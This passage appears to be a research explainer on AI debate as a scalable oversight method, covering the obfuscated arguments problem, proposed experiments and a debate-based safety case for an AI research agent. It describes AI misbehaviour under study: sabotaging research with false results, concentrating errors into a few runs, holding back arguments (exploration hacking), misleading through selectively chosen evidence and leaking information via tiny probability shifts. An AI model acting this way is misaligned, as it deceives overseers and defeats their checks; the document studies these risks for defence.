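However, when people mark the errors in a collection of proofs, they can mark only the errors they find. A proof with a flaw that no expert could locate would have every step marked correct. The proofs in *Hard2Verify* also came from writers who had not been rewarded for defending a false conclusion.

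### Two ideas for better tests

In 2025 Barnes agreed with Irving that most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to reveal the problem. She wanted well-informed, well-trained human judges who engage deeply with each debate. She wanted to know whether they reach the right answer very reliably, rather than whether debate beats some baseline by a statistically significant margin. Detecting a small improvement takes many debates, so each one has to be cheap and shallow.

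For example, researchers would need about 390 debates in each of two groups to have a good chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 50% to 60%. Even if they detected that rise, obfuscated arguments could still be causing the judge to decide two debates in five wrongly. By contrast, if a judge decided 29 out of 29 debates correctly, the researchers could be 95% confident that the judge is right more than 90% of the time on such questions, and with so few debates they could spend a day on each.

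Pfau, by contrast, thought current models already generalize fairly well from checkable tasks to looser questions, and that debate's practical value depends on the resources needed to make this generalization more reliable. He intended his "proof advice" questions about textbook proofs to measure how often stable arguments are available. They wouldn't detect obfuscation on their own, because both debaters can read the textbook's proof and the dishonest one knows what it is misrepresenting.

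Barnes's design would better reveal that honest debaters lose. To find out why they lose, researchers would still have to ask both sides where they thought the flaw was.

Pfau has since worked on the Arcadia experiments and mentored Wells and Velja, but both projects used mathematics, code or puzzles with known answers. Wells and colleagues asked readers to suggest data sets of questions that a computer can score and that models can still improve on, and developers have already trained models heavily on many of the obvious candidates. One of the open problems UK AISI lists is to create a set of debate questions on which a dishonest AI could successfully obfuscate, and nobody appears to have published such a set.

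### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive experiment needs arguments in which the researchers can check every leaf but the debaters lack the resources to. Arguments about large computer programs might work. The researchers would choose a program that they know fails under some conditions, and make one debater argue that it never fails. The debater would split this claim into ten subclaims, then split each subclaim the same way for two more levels, ending with 1,000 statements about small pieces of code. The opponent would know that the program fails but not why.

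The researchers could test all 1,000 statements on hardware that the debaters can't use. Deciding each debate from these results would rule out judge hacking at the leaves. An automatic check would also have to reject any split in which the subclaims could all be true while the main claim is false.

Before each choice of a subclaim, the researchers would ask the opponent for the probability that the program fails and for the subclaim, out of ten, most likely to be false. They would ask a copy of the author the same questions, then ask both again with ten times as much computing power. If one subclaim in ten is false, a debater that guesses will be right about 10 times in 100, and rarely more than 16 times, so 30 correct answers would show that it is not just guessing. The clearest sign of learned obfuscation would be a fall in both debaters' success rates toward 10% during training, while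 the opponent still gave a very high probability that the program fails.

The test would need two controls. One is the factoring argument, where neither side should do better than chance. The other is an ordinary bug planted by a programmer, which a good opponent should usually find. If the measurements didn't differ between these two cases, they wouldn't be reliable enough to interpret in any other case.

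Ordinary training might also fail to discover obfuscation even if the strategy works. The researchers should therefore give the dishonest debater Barnes and Christiano's recipe and reward it directly when the opponent picks the wrong subclaim. If the debater still couldn't reduce the opponent's success rate to chance, that would be evidence that obfuscation is difficult in programming.

Finding suitable questions outside programming and mathematics is probably a bigger obstacle than cost. Wells and colleagues estimate that one of their training runs costs about $250, and a well-funded laboratory could afford even a hundred times that. But no computer can check a thousand claims about where commuters will live, so a test on questions like that would have to rely on patient human judges similar to Barnes's.

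## How much do safety plans based on debate depend on a solution?

Developers may want to use debate before anyone knows whether trained debaters learn to obfuscate. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) worked out what developers would have to show first in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues call theirs a sketch because much of the evidence doesn't exist yet, and they didn't think current techniques were enough to turn it into a strong case.

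### A plan for an AI that does research

The system in the sketch is an AI agent that does AI research for the company that built it. The danger is that it sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline data centre. Developers send in a question, let it work for perhaps 12 hours, receive something like a research paper and then reset the data centre. Each run would replace one or two weeks of a person's work.

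The developers would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has made the agent good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game answers nearly all questions correctly.
3. The agent stays that accurate in use, because the developers keep holding debates about its answers and actions and keep training it on the verdicts.
4. The remaining errors can't do serious harm, because sabotage takes many bad actions and each run is short and isolated.

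Suppose a run consists of 1,000 actions and sabotage requires at least ten bad ones. If the agent errs on 0.1% of its actions, and the errors are independent, about one run in nine million will contain ten or more errors. If it errs on 1%, more than half of all runs will. But an agent that chose when to err could take ten bad actions in one run out of ten and none in the others, and its error rate would still average 0.1%. The fourth claim therefore requires both a very low error rate and some reason to think that the agent can't concentrate its errors in a few runs.

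### If obfuscated arguments win

The obfuscated arguments problem threatens the second claim. Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary process, M, that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and has simulated human judges decide every path. M would take far too much computation to run, but they expect its answers to be mostly true. They need to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as M. An obfuscated argument undermines this step, because M would check the false leaf and a debate that follows one path would probably miss it.

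The first claim could still be true, but that would make things worse, because an agent that got better at the game or explored more strategies during training would find more obfuscated arguments. The third claim would not help, because further training on the same verdicts would reward the same arguments. The fourth needs a low error rate, and the developers could no longer justify claiming one.

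The plan includes an extra check on each finished paper, in which developers train a version of the agent to look for untrue claims, hold several debates about the paper, and use the paper only if it survives them all. This works well for ordinary mistakes. If each debate has an independent 20% chance of exposing a mistake, 20 debates will expose it about 99% of the time. But if the mistake is in one of 1,000 steps and nobody knows which, a debate that picks a step at random has a 0.1% chance of exposing it, and 20 debates have about a 2% chance.

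### If honest arguments lose

Buhl and colleagues had prover-estimator debate in mind. In theory, this protocol stops obfuscated arguments from winning, but it requires honest provers to have stable arguments. Buhl and colleagues say the protocol returns no answer when a question is unstable, so instability makes debate less useful but not less safe.

A developer would need a way to recognise such a question. The published rules require the prover to answer yes or no every time, and from a low average reward the developer could infer only that something was wrong, not which answers to distrust. Li and colleagues' later protocol would make this easier, because its guarantee holds for each question. A developer could run one set of debates with an AI arguing for "yes" and another with an AI arguing for "no", and record "no answer" if neither AI won reliably.

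In one research task from the sketch, the agent has to improve a way of training models so that each part handles one subject, which would let developers remove dangerous knowledge by switching off a part. Suppose the agent returns a method and claims that nobody can recover the knowledge afterwards. The agent would have to show that every attempt at recovery fails, because an opponent could refute the claim with one success. If there are 1,000 kinds of attempt, ρ is 1,000, as it was for the bridge. Without a solution to the obfuscated arguments problem, an honest agent couldn't earn a useful reward for this argument, even if the method worked.

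The developers would still want the agent to get better at such research, so they would need another source of reward. They could give the treated model an exam on the dangerous subject and reward the agent when the model fails. But a model can fail the exam while keeping the knowledge, and the agent would learn to produce such models. They could also ask experts to grade the agent's papers, but this would reward mistakes that the experts overlook.

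Suppose debate can settle 70 of every 100 research questions and gets 1% of those wrong, while expert grading leaves the agent wrong on 20% of the other 30. The agent would then be wrong on 6.7% of all questions. Almost all of these errors would come from the questions debate couldn't settle, so making debate more accurate on the questions it can settle would hardly help.

The developers could leave the difficult questions out of training, but they would then have to hope that honesty on other questions carried over to the difficult ones. They could also change the system so that its safety didn't depend on such a fragile claim, for example by continuing to monitor what users ask, so that recovering the knowledge wouldn't be enough to misuse it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases for trying to justify a system after its developers have built it. In established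 safety-critical industries, engineers use safety cases throughout a system's life to reduce hazards. If a question is unanswerable, redesigning the system may be more realistic than waiting for a better debate protocol.

### How much would be lost?

Barnes and Christiano concluded in 2020 that debate could be trusted only for arguments that were small compared with the computing power available for training, or that would fail only if they had many flaws. Suppose developers can run 10,000 checks per question. They can check every leaf of an argument with 10,000 leaves. They can also handle an argument with a million leaves if a false conclusion requires at least 460 false leaves, because random checks will then find a false leaf about 99% of the time. This would cover many arguments that are too long for a person to read. But Barnes and Christiano wanted a model to reveal all the consequences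 that led it to recommend a plan, and its reasons might depend on far more than 10,000 facts.

The 2026 results mostly support their view. One of the sketch's research goals was a protocol that doesn't require stability, and Li and colleagues' lower bound suggests that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can achieve this.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept the limit but think debate is still worth using. Their protocol rejects unstable arguments whether the claim is true or false, which they prefer to accepting false claims. This is a good defence for much of the agent's empirical work, where a conclusion can rest on many experiments. It is weaker for claims that nothing can go wrong, which are often the ones a safety team most needs to establish. It also depends on developers not treating a missing answer as permission to go ahead.

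Barnes described two more optimistic possibilities in 2025. The first was that obfuscated arguments rarely cause trouble in practice. They might be hard to construct for most claims, and then the second claim of the safety case might hold even under older debate rules. Or most things debaters know might have a compact, stable argument, so few questions would go unanswered. Rohin Shah, who summarised the 2020 findings for the Alignment Newsletter, was also unsure whether the problem would matter in practice. He thought general techniques for making models robust might deal with it, but said he was very confused about the question.

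Barnes's second hope was for a protocol that recognises when debaters would easily find a flaw if there was one. A judge could then trust a long conjunctive argument if the debaters understood its structure, as they do with the proof behind a primality test. This would recover many of the honest arguments that prover-estimator debate rejects. Barnes didn't expect the protocol to reveal everything a model knows, because there may be no argument a person could understand for some of that knowledge. Nobody has built such a protocol, and the experiments so far can't show whether the first hope is justified.

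Chen and colleagues think that relying on a second debater may be a mistake. Debate assumes that training gives both AIs the right incentives, that they are equally able, and that one of them is truthful. Chen and colleagues find the last assumption particularly worrying because it depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute, and an obfuscated argument is easy to make and very hard to refute. Two copies of one agent would be equally able, but they might miss the same mistakes.

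But removing the opponent wouldn't help with the 1,000 attempts to recover dangerous knowledge. The single-prover method that relies on random checks works only if a few wrong answers can't change the conclusion, and here a single wrong answer would change it. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) describes a small test of another single-prover method on majority votes about images. In the largest cases, the checker did less work than calculating the result itself would have taken, but the prover did about 60 times as much. The researchers had also selected images for which many wrong answers wouldn't change the result of the vote. They acknowledge that a checker could estimate such a vote by sampling, without any prover.

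Irving, who helped write both the original debate paper and the safety case sketch, has left UK AISI and now works on a wider range of methods. He co-founded Resolution, a non-profit that pursues several neglected approaches to alignment. In June 2026 he told the podcast host Tom Reed that AI companies' plans for alignment might work but that nobody had a strong argument that they would. He expected the hardest part to begin when people could no longer judge models' work and the models increasingly determined the feedback used to train their successors. In August he debated the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky said that aligning AI far beyond human ability was probably out of reach for current institutions, and Irving indicated strong disagreement.

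### Gaps that a solution would leave

Even a perfect solution to the obfuscated arguments problem wouldn't let developers complete the safety case. Buhl and colleagues describe exploration hacking as a major gap, because an agent that holds back its best arguments can keep training from reaching the honest strategy. They suggest sampling many arguments from a trusted model and using the best ones to estimate how well the agent should be able to do. Worse performance would be a reason to suspect that the agent was holding back, but they don't know how to get a reliable guarantee.

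They expect good human judgement to be among the hardest things to secure. Random mistakes should average out over training, but shared biases won't, and M would have them too. One suggestion is to let debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased.

Lechner and colleagues found that, in the worst case, even a few wrong verdicts can cause a learner to make many more mistakes. They constructed problems that a learner can master after d mistakes if the judge is always right. If k verdicts are wrong, the number of mistakes every learner makes is at least proportional to d × k. Setting aside the constant in that formula, 50 wrong verdicts on a problem with a d of 20 would mean about 1,000 mistakes instead of 20. Nobody knows how closely real debate training resembles these specially constructed problems.

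Prover-estimator debate also lacks cross-examination, so a debater could change the meaning of a word between subclaims, as one did with "displacement" in the iceberg debate.

An agent can also mislead without saying anything false. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debater who correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe but chooses evidence that suggests neglected maintenance was to blame. The judge reaches the right verdict but also comes to blame maintenance, which nobody had debated. A research agent could do the same by choosing, from many sound experiments, those that favour the kind of model it wants the company to build.

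Holland and colleagues calculated how much a debater could reveal in this way in doubly-efficient debate, where the debater reports a probability at every step. If small errors don't grow on their way to the conclusion, the debater can shift each probability by up to about 0.04 percentage points with almost no effect on its chance of winning. Over roughly six million steps, these shifts could reveal a substantial part of the answer to a hidden yes-or-no question. The researchers propose also letting the opponent challenge the average error over many recent steps. Averaging over 10,000 steps would catch steady shifts about a hundred times smaller than checking a single step could. This change gives the judge more work and restricts only this way of passing information.

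Developers might also want to keep some evidence from the judge, for instance if it describes how to recover dangerous knowledge. Chiesa and colleagues showed that when human judgement is a black box, no debate with an efficient honest opponent can guarantee in general that such evidence stays hidden.

The sketch applies only where a few errors are tolerable, and Buhl and colleagues think this probably won't be true of the most dangerous superhuman systems. If one bad action could cause a catastrophe, retraining the agent afterwards would be too late. Developers would need evidence that the agent won't behave differently when it has a chance to do serious harm, and a debate protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments wouldn't provide that evidence.
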